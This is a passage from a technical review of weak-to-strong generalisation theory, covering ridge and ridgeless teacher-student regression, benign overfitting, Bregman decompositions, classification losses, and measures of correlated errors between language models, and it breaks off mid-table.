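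In one example, a = 2 and the truth's squared size in direction k is proportional to k^(−3). Both networks are very wide, and the student gets as many pseudo-labels as the teacher has true labels, so N = n. The teacher's penalty, α_w = 1/n², is far too small, and the student's is α_s = n^(−2/3).

A ridge penalty mostly suppresses directions with a variance below it, so the teacher keeps about the first n directions, those with k^(−2) above n^(−2). Estimating n weights from n noisy labels gives a variance of order n/n, so the teacher's risk does not fall as n grows. The student keeps about the first n^(1/3) directions, so its variance is of order n^(1/3)/n = n^(−2/3). The part of the truth that it discards, the sum of k^(−3) over all later directions, is also of order (n^(1/3))^(−2) = n^(−2/3). If the teacher goes from 1,000 true labels to a million, its risk stays about the same, while the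 student's risk falls by a factor of about 100.

A teacher with the same penalty as the student would also achieve the exponent 2/3, which is the best any teacher could achieve on this problem. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, a student cannot have a better exponent than an optimally tuned teacher. They also show that a student can improve on its teacher only if it keeps fewer directions, and that a student can always improve on the exponent of a teacher whose error is mostly label-noise variance. If pseudo-labels are so plentiful that the penalty has no effect, then to improve on its teacher, the student must be the smaller network, with fewer features.

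A student can also beat some teachers without label noise, but only if it is wider than the teacher and the teacher's error comes mainly from its small number of random features. Wu and colleagues call this bias reduction because they reserve "variance" for label noise. Oliveira and Paquette would count the same kind of error as variance.

These exponents come from approximate formulas for the two risks. Wu and colleagues prove that the formulas are accurate in only some of the settings they compare, but simulations with 20,000 feature directions agreed well with the formulas.

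### Too few pseudo-labels to copy the teacher

Zeinalpour and Najafi use neither a penalty nor early stopping. Their teacher and student use the same p features and both train by ridgeless regression, the teacher on n < p true labels and the student on N pseudo-labels. This leaves a lack of data as the only possible limit on the student.

Each pseudo-label gives the student an exact linear equation, φ(xᵢ)·θ = φ(xᵢ)·θ_w. When N is at least p, the only solution is θ = θ_w, so the student copies the teacher exactly. When N is below p, there are infinitely many solutions, and ridgeless regression picks the one with the smallest norm. This solution is the projection of θ_w onto the N-dimensional space spanned by the student's input vectors. For example, if the teacher's weights are (3, 1) and the student sees the single input (1, 1) with pseudo-label 4, the student's weights are (2, 2). An input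 in another direction would give a different projection, so the part of the teacher's weights that the student keeps depends on which inputs are randomly drawn.

Whether this helps depends on the variances of the features. Suppose first that they are all equal to 1. Zeinalpour and Najafi do not give a formula for the student's risk in this case, but one follows from the projection in a few lines. Write Π for the projection. The student's error is

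Πθ_w − θ* = Π(θ_w − θ*) − (I − Π)θ*.

The two parts on the right are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. A random N-dimensional space with no preferred orientation keeps, on average, a fraction N/p of any squared length. The squared length of θ_w − θ* is the teacher's risk, and that of θ* is the risk of predicting zero. Therefore

student's risk = (N/p) × teacher's risk + (1 − N/p) × risk of predicting zero.

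The student's risk always lies between the teacher's and that of a model that predicts zero for every input. The student can therefore have lower risk than the teacher only if predicting zero has lower risk than both. With p = 100, n = 50, σ² = 100 and true weights of variance 1, the risk is 152 for the teacher, 126 for a student trained on 50 pseudo-labels, and 100 for predicting zero.

Zeinalpour and Najafi remark that no gain is possible with equal variances, because the projection shrinks the signal and the teacher's error by the same factor. The numbers above are a counterexample. Shrinking the error lowers the risk and shrinking the signal raises it, so the risk falls overall if the error is larger than the signal. With true weights of variance 1, the error is larger when σ² > p − n − 1. For any fixed noise level, this condition fails once p is large enough and n stays a fixed fraction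 of p, so the remark holds in the limit they study. The risk formula of Moniri and Hassani agrees with this calculation. With no penalty on the student and N below p, it predicts a gain exactly when the teacher is worse than predicting zero.

When the features have unequal variances, the student's input vectors point mostly along the high-variance directions, and the projection preserves those directions better than the others. The signal is also concentrated in those directions, because a weight of a given size contributes more to the prediction when its feature varies more. The teacher's noise is spread over many more directions, so the projection can remove more noise than signal.

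Zeinalpour and Najafi make this precise when the variances fall as i^(−a) and the true weights have the same expected size in every direction. Their results depend on whether N grows with p or stays fixed.

| Decay a | N is a fixed share of p | N is fixed while p grows, low noise |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | Gain for every share below 1 | Loss at N = 1, gain above some critical N |
| Between 2 and 2.41 | Gain only above a critical share | No gain at any N |

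When a is between 1 and 2, the critical N grows as the noise falls, because a more accurate teacher has less error to remove. At a = 1.8 and low noise, halving the noise variance multiplies the critical N by about 2.4. In simulations with p = 400, n = 200 and σ² = 0.5, the gain began at about N = 17 for a = 1.8 (the formula gave 15) and at about N = 38 for a = 2.2 (the formula gave 34).

The paper concentrates on when a gain occurs, but its formulas also show that the gain can be modest. At a = 2.2 and σ² = 0.5, the teacher's risk is about 1.0 and predicting zero gives 1.5, so the teacher has learned something useful. A student trained on 200 pseudo-labels reduces the risk to about 0.9. Scarce data does regularise the student, but the best ridge penalty on the teacher would have reduced the risk much further, to about 0.06.

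At the higher noise level of σ² = 2, the simulations showed a gain at N = 1 or 2, a loss from about N = 3 to 29, and a gain again at larger N. The teacher's risk here is about 4, more than twice that of predicting zero, so beating the teacher does not show that a student is accurate.

### Do more pseudo-labels help?

Dong and colleagues find that every additional pseudo-label lowers the student's variance, while Zeinalpour and Najafi find that too many pseudo-labels eliminate the gain. These results do not conflict because they concern different situations.

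Dong and colleagues assume that N is larger than d_s and that the student's features differ from the teacher's, so more pseudo-labels average out the error that the student cannot represent. In the ridgeless model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, N is below p and the features are identical, so none of the teacher's error lies outside the student's features and there is nothing to average out. Each new pseudo-label only lets the student copy one more direction of the teacher, including the error in that direction. When N reaches p, the student copies the teacher exactly, and the formula of Dong and colleagues gives the same result for two models with identical features.

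A second model by Zeinalpour and Najafi contains both effects. The inputs have p = 400 coordinates, of which 20 carry the signal, and the labels have no noise. The teacher has 16 random features, each a random mixture of the coordinates, and the student has 320. According to their limiting formulas, the student beats its teacher when N is between about 45 and 143, does worse between 143 and 649, and beats it again at every larger N.

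With fewer than 320 pseudo-labels, the student can fit all of them exactly, and the shortage of labels keeps it from copying more of the teacher. Near 320, the student can only just fit every label and its weights become very unstable, so its risk rises sharply. Above 320, the student has more labels than features and can no longer fit them all. With only 320 features for 400 coordinates, it can never copy the teacher completely, and further labels average out the part it cannot fit, as in the theory of Dong and colleagues. A student with more than 400 features would not have this limit and would become an exact copy once it had more than 400 pseudo-labels.

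Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a study of language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), as support for their view. According to them, students in that study began to overfit to their teachers beyond a certain number of teacher-labelled examples, and the gain then shrank towards zero even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

If the student got worse with more pseudo-labels, that would fit the scarce-data theory, but early stopping predicts the same decline. When a language model sees each example only once, more examples also mean longer training, which gives the model more time to learn the slow components that contain the teacher's random error. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by fixing the number of training steps and varying only the number of distinct pseudo-labels. If scarce data is the cause, the student should still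 get worse as that number grows.

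## Classification, other losses and trained networks

The exact formulas for regression rely on the student's predictions being linear in the labels and its features staying fixed during training. Linearity makes it possible to track the teacher's noise separately from the signal, and fixed features determine in advance how much of that noise the student keeps. Neither condition holds for a large network trained as a classifier, because cross-entropy makes the fit nonlinear in the labels and training changes the features.

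### Fine-tuning as regression on gradients

Dong and colleagues apply their theory to fine-tuned networks by using the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters as features. Let F(x; θ₀) be the output of the pretrained network and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to its parameters. If Δ is small, the new output is close to

F(x; θ₀) + ∇F(x; θ₀)·Δ,

where the gradient ∇F(x; θ₀) is the list of those derivatives. It does not depend on Δ, so fine-tuning amounts to linear regression on fixed features, with Δ as the weights and the gap between the label and the pretrained output as the target. Theorists call this the *kernel regime*, because the fit depends on the inputs only through the products of their gradients, which form a matrix known as a kernel.

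A network with two parameters shows where the approximation fails. Its output is abx, with a = b = 1 after pretraining, so both gradient features, bx and ax, equal x. If fine-tuning raises a and b by 0.05 each, the output is 1.1025x and the approximation gives 1.10x. If it raises them by 0.5 each, the output is 2.25x and the approximation gives 2x. In the second case both features grow from x to 1.5x, so they can't be treated as fixed.

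Malladi and colleagues tested the approximation on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023). When they phrased 14 language tasks as filling in a missing word, as in the models' pretraining, fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel regime predicts. They mostly used small training sets, so the result does not show how a much larger model behaves when trained on tens of thousands of pseudo-labels.

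Burns and colleagues found that full fine-tuning works better than training only the final layer, which Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, take as a reason to study networks whose features change. The finding is not enough to show that changing features cause the improvement, because the kernel regime also predicts an advantage: the derivatives with respect to earlier layers supply additional fixed features. A sharper test would hold the gradients at their pretrained values, train only Δ, and compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same pseudo-labels.

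Even where the approximation holds, the ridgeless theorem applies to a student with a billion parameters only if the student's gradient features span far fewer directions than there are pseudo-labels. The approximation also does not help decide between the two explanations of the gain, because a linear student leaves out any error its features cannot express, whether that error is noise or a systematic mistake.

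### Averaging over the teachers that might have been

Averaging over many training runs removes the need for the linear model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare the expected risks of student and teacher for any Bregman divergence, a family of losses that includes squared error and the KL divergence. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the misfit theorem to this same family.

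The argument is easiest for squared error. Let f be the truth, g the teacher and s the student, and let E denote the average over inputs and all the randomness in training both models.

1. As in the proof of the misfit theorem, E(g − f)² = E(g − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2E[(g − s)(s − f)].
2. Several different teachers could have led to the same trained student. Let ḡ be the average prediction of those teachers. Once we fix the student, only g still varies in the last term, so we can replace it with ḡ.
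3. Rearranging gives: student's risk = teacher's risk − misfit + 2E[(ḡ − s)(f − s)].
4. If the student predicts exactly ḡ, the last term is zero and the gain equals the expected misfit. Otherwise the last term is at most 2√(student's risk) · √(E(ḡ − s)²).

For a general Bregman divergence D, the result is

E D(f, s) ≤ E D(f, g) − E D(s, g) + ε,

where ε vanishes when the student matches a suitable average of the teachers. For the KL divergence, this means averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Two teachers that give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 then average to 0.75, not 0.70.

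The proof assumes that the student is close to ḡ, rather than that the set of student functions is convex or the target is realisable. Its guarantee holds on average over training runs, not for each pair of models.

The earlier coin-flip example shows what closeness to ḡ requires. The truth is 2u, and the student has only the feature u. Suppose a teacher predicts 2u ± 0.3u ± 0.4v, with both signs varying independently from one teacher to the next. A student that has learned 2.3u could have had a teacher that predicted either 2.3u + 0.4v or 2.3u − 0.4v. The average of these two predictions is 2.3u, which is also the student's prediction, so the theorem gives the full gain of 0.16.

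If every teacher has the same +0.4v, the average is 2.3u + 0.4v, which the student does not match. The bound on the last term is 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24, more than the misfit of 0.16, so the theorem guarantees no gain. The student still gains exactly 0.16, because it cannot represent v. When the student matches ḡ, its gain comes entirely from differences between teachers. The average-teacher claim is therefore a version of the variance account, where "variance" means anything that differs between teachers. The claim does not explain the gain from dropping a mistake that all the teachers share.

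Matching ḡ does not ensure a gain either. If a student copies its teacher exactly, every teacher that could have produced that student makes the same predictions as the student. The student therefore matches their average, ḡ, but the misfit and the gain are both zero.

Xu and colleagues therefore give an example in which the misfit stays positive. The teacher is linear in p inputs, with random weights of variance B around a fixed mean. The student is a very wide random-feature network trained by ridge regression on N pseudo-labels, where N is less than p. As the models grow, the student approaches ḡ and its gain approaches B(1 − N/p). They read this as evidence that a large enough student converges to the average teacher.

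The example has a weakness, however, because the squared length of the mean weights stays bounded while p grows. In the limit, the average teacher therefore predicts almost nothing, and an individual teacher's output is nearly all noise. If the truth has an average square of 1, B = 1 and N is a quarter of p, the teacher's risk is 2, the student's is 1.25, and the risk of predicting zero everywhere is 1. The student has lower risk than its teacher because it shrinks the teacher's predictions, and each extra pseudo-label reduces the gain. The example therefore shows the effect of scarce pseudo-labels that Zeinalpour and Najafi describe, not the averaging of noise over many labels.

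### What the experiments on losses measured

Xu and colleagues approximated the average teacher by training several teachers on separate data and averaging their predictions. In one test they drew five separate sets of 10,000 Amazon reviews, trained a teacher on half of each set and students on the other half, and repeated this with four random seeds. The models came from the GPT-2 and Qwen families. Students trained on averaged labels had a lower test loss than students with a single teacher, mainly because their variance was lower. That variance included the effects of data sampling, initialisation and optimisation.

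The experiment confirms that explicitly averaging teachers helps, but a student trained by one teacher might not get the same benefit. The experiment also averaged over all the teachers, whereas ḡ includes only those that could have led to a particular student. Bias was much larger than variance in these students. Larger students improved mainly by lowering their bias, though the Qwen-7B student had a lower loss than the Qwen-14B student.

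For classifiers, the theory also suggests a change of training loss. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability y and the student gives it q. Ordinary cross-entropy is −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = y. *Reverse cross-entropy* swaps y and q to give −q log y − (1 − q) log(1 − y). This is a straight line in q, so its minimum is at q = 1 whenever y is above one half. A student that minimises it becomes fully confident in whichever answer the teacher rates as more likely, whether the teacher's probability for that answer was 0.51 or 0.99.

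Xu and colleagues compared the losses on two sets of chatbot replies, with six pairs of models for each.

| Student's test accuracy, % | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Confidence-dependent mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-2 teaches GPT-2 Large | 93.88 | 94.55 | 94.78 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen-1.8B teaches Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 96.08 |
| Human preferences, GPT-2 teaches GPT-2 Large | 67.69 | 67.97 | 67.82 |
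| Human preferences, Qwen-1.8B teaches Qwen-14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 69.20 |

Ordinary cross-entropy did better for five of the six pairs on the harmlessness data, where students were right at least 93% of the time. Reverse cross-entropy did better for all six on the harder preference data, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The mixture uses the reverse loss only where the teacher is unsure. Its figures come from the best of several settings, so the comparison somewhat favours it over the two plain losses.

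These comparisons concern how to use a teacher's uncertainty and do not explain why a student beats its teacher, but they are relevant to the kernel regime. The reverse loss moved the parameters farther from their pretrained values than cross-entropy did, except when the labels carried no information. How well the linear approximation works may therefore depend on the loss as well as the network.

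### Labels that are barely better than chance

Classification allows a more extreme result than regression. Wu and Sahai (2024) prove in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that a student can approach perfect accuracy even when its teacher's accuracy approaches 50%, the level of a random guess.

In this setup, the features are independent Gaussians, and the true label is the sign of one of them. The teacher and the student both have far more features than training examples. Each fits its +1 and −1 labels exactly, using the smallest weights that do so, as in ridgeless regression. The teacher trains on n correctly labelled inputs, so its errors come from which inputs it happened to receive, not from label noise. The pseudo-labels are the teacher's yes-or-no answers, though using its numerical scores instead would change the results by at most constant factors.

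Wu and Sahai include all of the teacher's features among the student's, to exclude the easy case in which the student cannot represent the teacher's noise. In each model, a few *favoured* features have a larger variance than the rest, and the feature that determines the label is among them. The student has an advantage because this feature is more strongly favoured in the student than in the teacher.

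Suppose that the student has n^a features in total, of which n^r are favoured, with variance n^(a − h). All other features have a variance of about 1, so a smaller h means stronger favouring. Let a_w and h_w be the teacher's values of a and h. The teacher's accuracy approaches 50% as n grows if a_w + 1 < 2h_w. With N = n^u pseudo-labels, the theorem places the boundary between the student's two phases at

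u = h_w − min(1 − r, a + 1 − 2h).

The student's error approaches zero above this value and 50% below it. The theorem also assumes that h_w > 1, u < h, and u < (a + 1 + h − h_w)/2.

For example, when n = 10,000, a = 2.5, r = 0.5, h = 1.5, a_w = 2 and h_w = 1.75, the student has 10 billion features, of which 100 have a variance of 10,000. The teacher has 100 million features, of which 100 have a variance of 10. The boundary is at n^1.25, or 100,000 pseudo-labels, and the theorem covers up to a million pseudo-labels.

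The number of pseudo-labels matters because signal and noise accumulate at different rates. Each pseudo-label is slightly correlated with the feature that determines the truth, so that feature's weight grows in proportion to N, while the weights other features gain from accidental correlations grow only as √N. The teacher's error is consistent, so its contribution also grows in proportion to N, but it lies mostly in features with little variance, which have little influence in a smallest-weights fit.

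In a rough calculation for the example, the teacher's accuracy is about 52.5%, and the student's is about 63% with 10,000 pseudo-labels, 80% with 100,000 and 89% with a million. Accuracy rises gradually at this scale, and the two sharp phases appear only as n grows much larger. The phases also depend on the assumption that a single favoured feature determines the label. Wu and Sahai expect real networks to move between intermediate levels of error instead.

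The position of the boundary is less certain than its existence. Their outline of the proof treats the teacher's weights as the direction that generates its labels, but a weight on a high-variance feature affects the labels more than an equal weight on a low-variance one. Correcting for this shows that the pseudo-labels are more informative than the outline assumes, and by a rough count it lowers the boundary in the example to about 10,000. The same correction would weaken their conclusion that a model at chance cannot improve by teaching an identical copy of itself. Zeinalpour and Najafi, who measured squared error, found gains between identical models when the features had unequal variances.

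Averaging and representation both contribute to this gain. The student averages away accidental correlations over many inputs, which works because its features already emphasise the right direction. The shortage of pseudo-labels relative to features also matters. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher once it has many more pseudo-labels than features.

The student's success is a case of benign overfitting, and Xue and colleagues show theoretically that such cases do not depend on Wu and Sahai's particular distribution.

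With many classes, weak labels can be more useful than the same number of correct ones. If each correct label names only one class, every class has few positive examples. A teacher that answers yes or no separately for each class gives the student many more positive examples. Wu and Sahai argue that in some settings the student succeeds with the teacher's labels but fails with correct ones. The advantage comes from the format of the labels, so it doesn't show that the teacher's errors are useful.

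### A student that learns what its teacher cannot use

In all the models so far, training changes only the weights on existing features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student with no pretraining, which has to learn its features from the pseudo-labels.

Each input in their model is a simplified image made of three patches. Two patches contain signals that indicate the label, and the third contains random noise. A signal can be easy or hard, so an input may have two easy signals, two hard ones, or one of each. The hard signal for a class can be either a vector ν or its negative −ν, and both indicate the same class.

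The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results. Its response to −ν is the negative of its response to ν, so the two cannot both push its output toward the same class. On inputs with only hard signals, its accuracy is exactly 50% regardless of its weights. The student has a layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative, so one neuron can respond to ν and another to −ν.

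The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain one easy and one hard signal, which the teacher labels correctly because of the easy signal. On inputs with only hard signals, the teacher's labels are right half the time, so the right and wrong labels cancel out. Suppose that 30% of inputs have one signal of each kind and 30% have only hard signals. Then about three quarters of all inputs with a hard signal have correct labels.

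Whether the student succeeds depends on N. Let b be the share of mixed inputs, σ the size of the noise in each coordinate and D the number of coordinates in a patch. When pseudo-labels are scarce, the student fits them all, largely by memorising the noise patches. Oh and colleagues prove that it nevertheless learns the hard signals if

N b²‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴D)

is above some constant. If the ratio is below another constant, the student's error stays at 12% or more of the share of hard-only inputs.

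With abundant pseudo-labels, the student learns the signals before it can memorise the noise. At an early point in training, it predicts the true label of every training input, including those the teacher labels wrongly. Oh and colleagues prove that stopping there gives low error on new inputs.

The simulation used b = 0.3, ‖ν‖ = 0.35, σ = 0.1 and D = 2,000. The teacher trained on 5,000 true labels and reached 85.1% test accuracy, close to the 85% implied by its 50% accuracy on hard-only inputs.

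| Pseudo-labels, N | Ratio | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Fits every pseudo-label, test accuracy close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Ends with higher test accuracy than the teacher |
| 20,000 | 135 | Nearly perfect test accuracy early on, then a decline |

The late decline has an intuitive explanation but no proof. Under the logistic loss, the better the model fits an example, the less that example influences training. If the student gives a correctly labelled example a score of 5 in favour of its label, and a wrongly labelled one a score of 5 against, the wrongly labelled example has about 150 times as much influence. The few wrong labels can then outweigh the many correct ones, and the student begins to lose the hard signals.

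Oh and colleagues also built a version of the task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They darkened the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard signals, surrounded every digit with noise, and paired odd digits with odd and even with even. The models had to tell odd pairs from even ones. A small fully connected network trained on 500 true labels produced the pseudo-labels for training a convolutional network.

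| Pseudo-labels | Teacher's accuracy, % | Student's accuracy, % (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 | 84.62 (3.95) |
| 1,000 | 85.93 | 88.34 (1.28) |
| 1,500 | 86.42 | 88.46 (2.85) |
| 2,000 | 86.69 | 87.44 (2.73) |
| 2,500 | 85.86 | 86.55 (1.22) |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak, with only five runs per row. The gain exceeds the standard deviation of the student's accuracy only at 1,000 pseudo-labels.

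Here too the gain combines a better representation with averaging. Only the student can represent both forms of the hard signal, and it can learn them because the teacher's mistakes on inputs with only hard signals cancel out. The teacher's training labels were all correct, so the averaging does not remove noise in those labels. The averaging also depends on the mix of data, because if nearly every input with a hard signal had only hard signals, right and wrong labels would be almost equally common and the student would have little to learn from.

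### Finding a direction within a known subspace

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak labels might elicit what a pretrained student already knows. Awano and Suzuki turn this idea into a theorem about a two-layer network that learns a reward, a number rating a chatbot's reply. The reward is a sum of contributions from several tasks. Each contribution depends only on the input's component along one direction, which is different for each task.

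Pretraining has given the student a k-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction for the task, but not the direction itself. The teacher is a small network specialised in this task, and its neurons already point in nearly the right direction. The student generates its own inputs, nearly all of them inside the subspace, and trains on a nonlinear transformation of the teacher's outputs.

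The subspace helps because a randomly oriented neuron in it starts closer to its target direction. The cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√k in k dimensions. With k = 128 that is 0.088, compared with 0.031 in a full input space of 1,024 dimensions. Early in training, each step increases the cosine by a fixed proportion of its current value. Awano and Suzuki prove that about k^(3/2) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to bring a constant fraction of the task's neurons close to the right direction. This number does not depend on the dimension of the full input space.

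In a simulation with these dimensions and two tasks, the target task's neurons that started with enough alignment reached a cosine of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, while the other task's neurons kept their direction almost perfectly. For comparison, the researchers trained the same student on true labels for the target task, with inputs from the whole space. After 20 million steps, its target neurons had not converged, and the other task's neurons had moved to a cosine of about 0.8 with the target direction, losing much of what they had represented.

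This comparison does not show that weak labels are better than true ones, because the two procedures also differed in their inputs, learning rates and treatment of the labels. A student trained on true labels could also generate inputs inside the subspace and apply the same transformation, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to do worse than a student trained on weak labels.

The theorem does not show that the student outperforms the teacher on the target task either, because the teacher's errors limit the accuracy that the theorem guarantees for the student's direction. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses the teacher because it learns the target direction while keeping its other abilities, which the teacher never had. This advantage comes from the student's representation, not from averaging away the teacher's errors.

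The result also covers only the directions of neurons, not the accuracy of predictions, because the analysis leaves out the student's output layer. Training that layer on the same labels could undo the benefit. The teacher's outputs contain almost no information about the other tasks, so an ordinary ridge fit would push the output weights for those tasks towards zero. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalising moves away from the pretrained weights, but have not analysed this.

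## Are real teachers' errors independent of what the student can represent?

A student averages out only the part of its teacher's error that its own features cannot express, and the size of that part depends on the pair of models. Dong and colleagues ran simulations with the correlation dimension d_sw set to 10, 50 or 90. Students gained more at the lower values, as the theory predicts. Real networks often learn from similar data, so the features of a teacher and student may overlap much more than a theorist would assume.

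### Five ResNets and CLIP

Dong and colleagues looked at this overlap in UTKFace, a set of 23,708 photographs of faces aged 0 to 116. The student was CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. The teachers were five image classifiers called ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers. The researchers froze all the networks and fitted only a final linear layer that predicts age, with a ridge penalty close to zero. They used 20,000 photographs for training and the rest for testing.

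Dong and colleagues estimated each intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of directions that together account for 99% of the variance in a network's features. CLIP has 768 features and an intrinsic dimension of 443. Estimating d_sw was harder because the networks have different numbers of features and no common coordinates, so they matched the two sets of features with a random rotation and measured the angles between them.

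| Teacher | Number of features | d_w | Estimated d_sw | d_sw/d_w | d_sw expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.6 | 0.86 | 167.9 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 130.0 | 0.87 | 129.8 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.1 | 0.58 | 301.1 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.5 | 0.58 | 354.7 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.9 | 0.58 | 339.7 |

The student tended to recover more of the performance gap when d_sw/d_w was lower, and Dong and colleagues conclude that differences between the models' features help. They also report larger gains when the student had a lower intrinsic dimension than its teacher. But both comparisons divide the models into the same two groups, two small ResNets and three large ones, so they amount to one observation.

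A more serious problem is that all five estimates are close to the overlap expected between unrelated subspaces, as shown in the last column of the table, which is not in the paper. A random d_s-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space captures, on average, a fraction d_s/D of the squared length of any direction, so its expected overlap with an unrelated d_w-dimensional subspace is d_s d_w/D. If D is the smaller of the two networks' feature counts, this formula matches all five estimates to within 0.2%.

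We should expect this from a random rotation, which erases any relation between the two networks' features. The estimate depends on how many features and directions each network has, not on whether the networks respond to the same things in a face. Using this method to compare CLIP with an exact copy of itself would give about 443²/768 = 256, although the true value is 443.

The same problem affects Dong and colleagues' other image experiment, which used coloured handwritten digits. They chose four ResNet teachers with similar intrinsic dimensions, between 117 and 128, but different estimates of d_sw. The estimates were 6.2 and 7.1 for the two teachers with 512 features, and 1.7 and 1.9 for the two with 2,048. Chance overlap, this time with D as the larger feature count, predicts all four to within about 7%. In a third experiment, with BERT teachers that classified the sentiment of film reviews,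 the estimates were within about 40% of chance overlap.

The UTKFace result is still some evidence that intrinsic dimension matters. The overlap cannot exceed the CLIP student's 443 directions, so at least 15% of ResNet50's directions and 28% of ResNet101's must lie outside the student's. The two small ResNets have fewer directions than the student, so all of theirs could lie within the student's. However, the small and large teachers may also differ in other ways that affect the gain.

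The overlap could be measured directly by passing the same photographs through both networks and computing the canonical correlations between their features across photographs, which doesn't require the features to share a coordinate system. For CLIP and ResNet50, unrelated features would overlap by about 443 × 522/23,708 ≈ 10 by chance, so the dataset is large enough to distinguish a large overlap from none.

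### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Instead of comparing features, one can compare answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a similarity measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It takes the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own stated probabilities, and compares this with the agreement we would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

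CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each put an average probability of 0.6 on the right answer to questions with four options. Independent models would agree on the right answer with probability 0.36 and on the same wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4/3 = 0.053, for a total of 0.413. If the two models agree with probability 0.65, CAPA is (0.65 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413) = 0.40. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

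Goel and colleagues trained students on pseudo-labels for 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers (p < 0.01). Goel and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has learned things the other has not.

This fits the theory better than the rotated features do, because CAPA depends on what the models predict. But it does not show that students failed to represent their teachers' errors. A student may answer differently from its teacher before training and still be able to learn the teacher's mistakes. Tasks also differ in difficulty, which can affect both similarity and the room for improvement.

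Differences in difficulty alone can produce a high CAPA. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Both always get the easy half right, and each guesses independently on the other half. Each model is right 75% of the time, and they agree 75% of the time, whereas the expected agreement in the formula is 62.5%. CAPA is therefore 0.33, even though the models' guesses are independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counts shared mistakes directly, across 349 models in one collection of benchmark results and 71 in another. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer. In one extreme case, models from Google and Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The paper found no public evidence of a direct relationship between the two, though agreement that close is hard to explain without one.

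*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3% of questions correctly compared with 90.5%. For Kohli's nine models, voting had made almost no difference. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% some model was right but the vote was wrong.

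How often two models make the same error varies greatly from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studies 700 pairs of models from different families on a set of difficult science questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair gets wrong, it measures the share on which both choose the same wrong answer. Four example pairs, chosen to span the distribution, ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. Two independent models that are each wrong 40% of the time, and choose evenly among three wrong options, would score about 0.08.

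However, a low score on this measure may mean only that one model is much better than the other. If the teacher is wrong on half the questions and the student on 5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if the teacher makes every one of the student's mistakes. For weak-to-strong generalisation, a more useful figure is the share of the *teacher's* mistakes that the student also makes after training.

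A student that gives the same wrong answer as its teacher before training can clearly represent the mistake, and a pseudo-label that repeats the mistake does nothing to correct it. But if the student starts with the right answer, we do not yet know whether it will keep that answer after training on the teacher's wrong one.

Goel et al. and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* both find that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more accurate. If this also holds between teachers and students, students will have less error to remove when their teachers are better. The trend may be partly an artefact, since benchmarks contain some wrong answer keys. On a test where 2% of the keys are wrong, two perfect models would be marked wrong on the same questions for the same answers. Results for two highly accurate models also provide little evidence about a weak teacher and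 a much stronger student, which is the case that matters here.

### Overlap depends on the data as well

Whether two features are correlated depends on the inputs, so the same student can inherit different amounts of error from the same teacher on different data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this for features that are related to the answer only by coincidence. For example, cows usually appear in photographs of pastures and camels in photographs of deserts, so a model may rely on the background.

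In their theory, a minority of the inputs have an unusual background. These inputs make up a share η_l of the teacher's labelled data and a share η_u of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student. Both models can represent the truth, and both use ridgeless regression, but the teacher's features mix the animal with more details of the background than the student's do. If η_u = η_l, the student always beats its teacher once it has enough pseudo-labels. If the two shares differ, the student can fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited pseudo-labels, and its gain tends to shrink as (η_u − η_l)² grows.

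A simpler version of their model shows why. Suppose the true label is a single feature z with mean zero and variance 1. The teacher estimates one weight for z on ordinary backgrounds and another on unusual ones, while the student has a single weight for both. The teacher trains on 1,000 labels with noise variance 1, and 100 of those labels come from unusual backgrounds. The variance of its estimated weight is about 1/900 for ordinary backgrounds and 1/100 for unusual ones.

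With unlimited pseudo-labels, the student learns an average of the teacher's two weights, in proportion to how often each background appears in its own data. Its variance is

(1/1,000) × [1 + (η_u − η_l)²/(η_l(1 − η_l))].

| Minority share in the student's data | Minority share in the test data | Teacher's variance | Student's variance |
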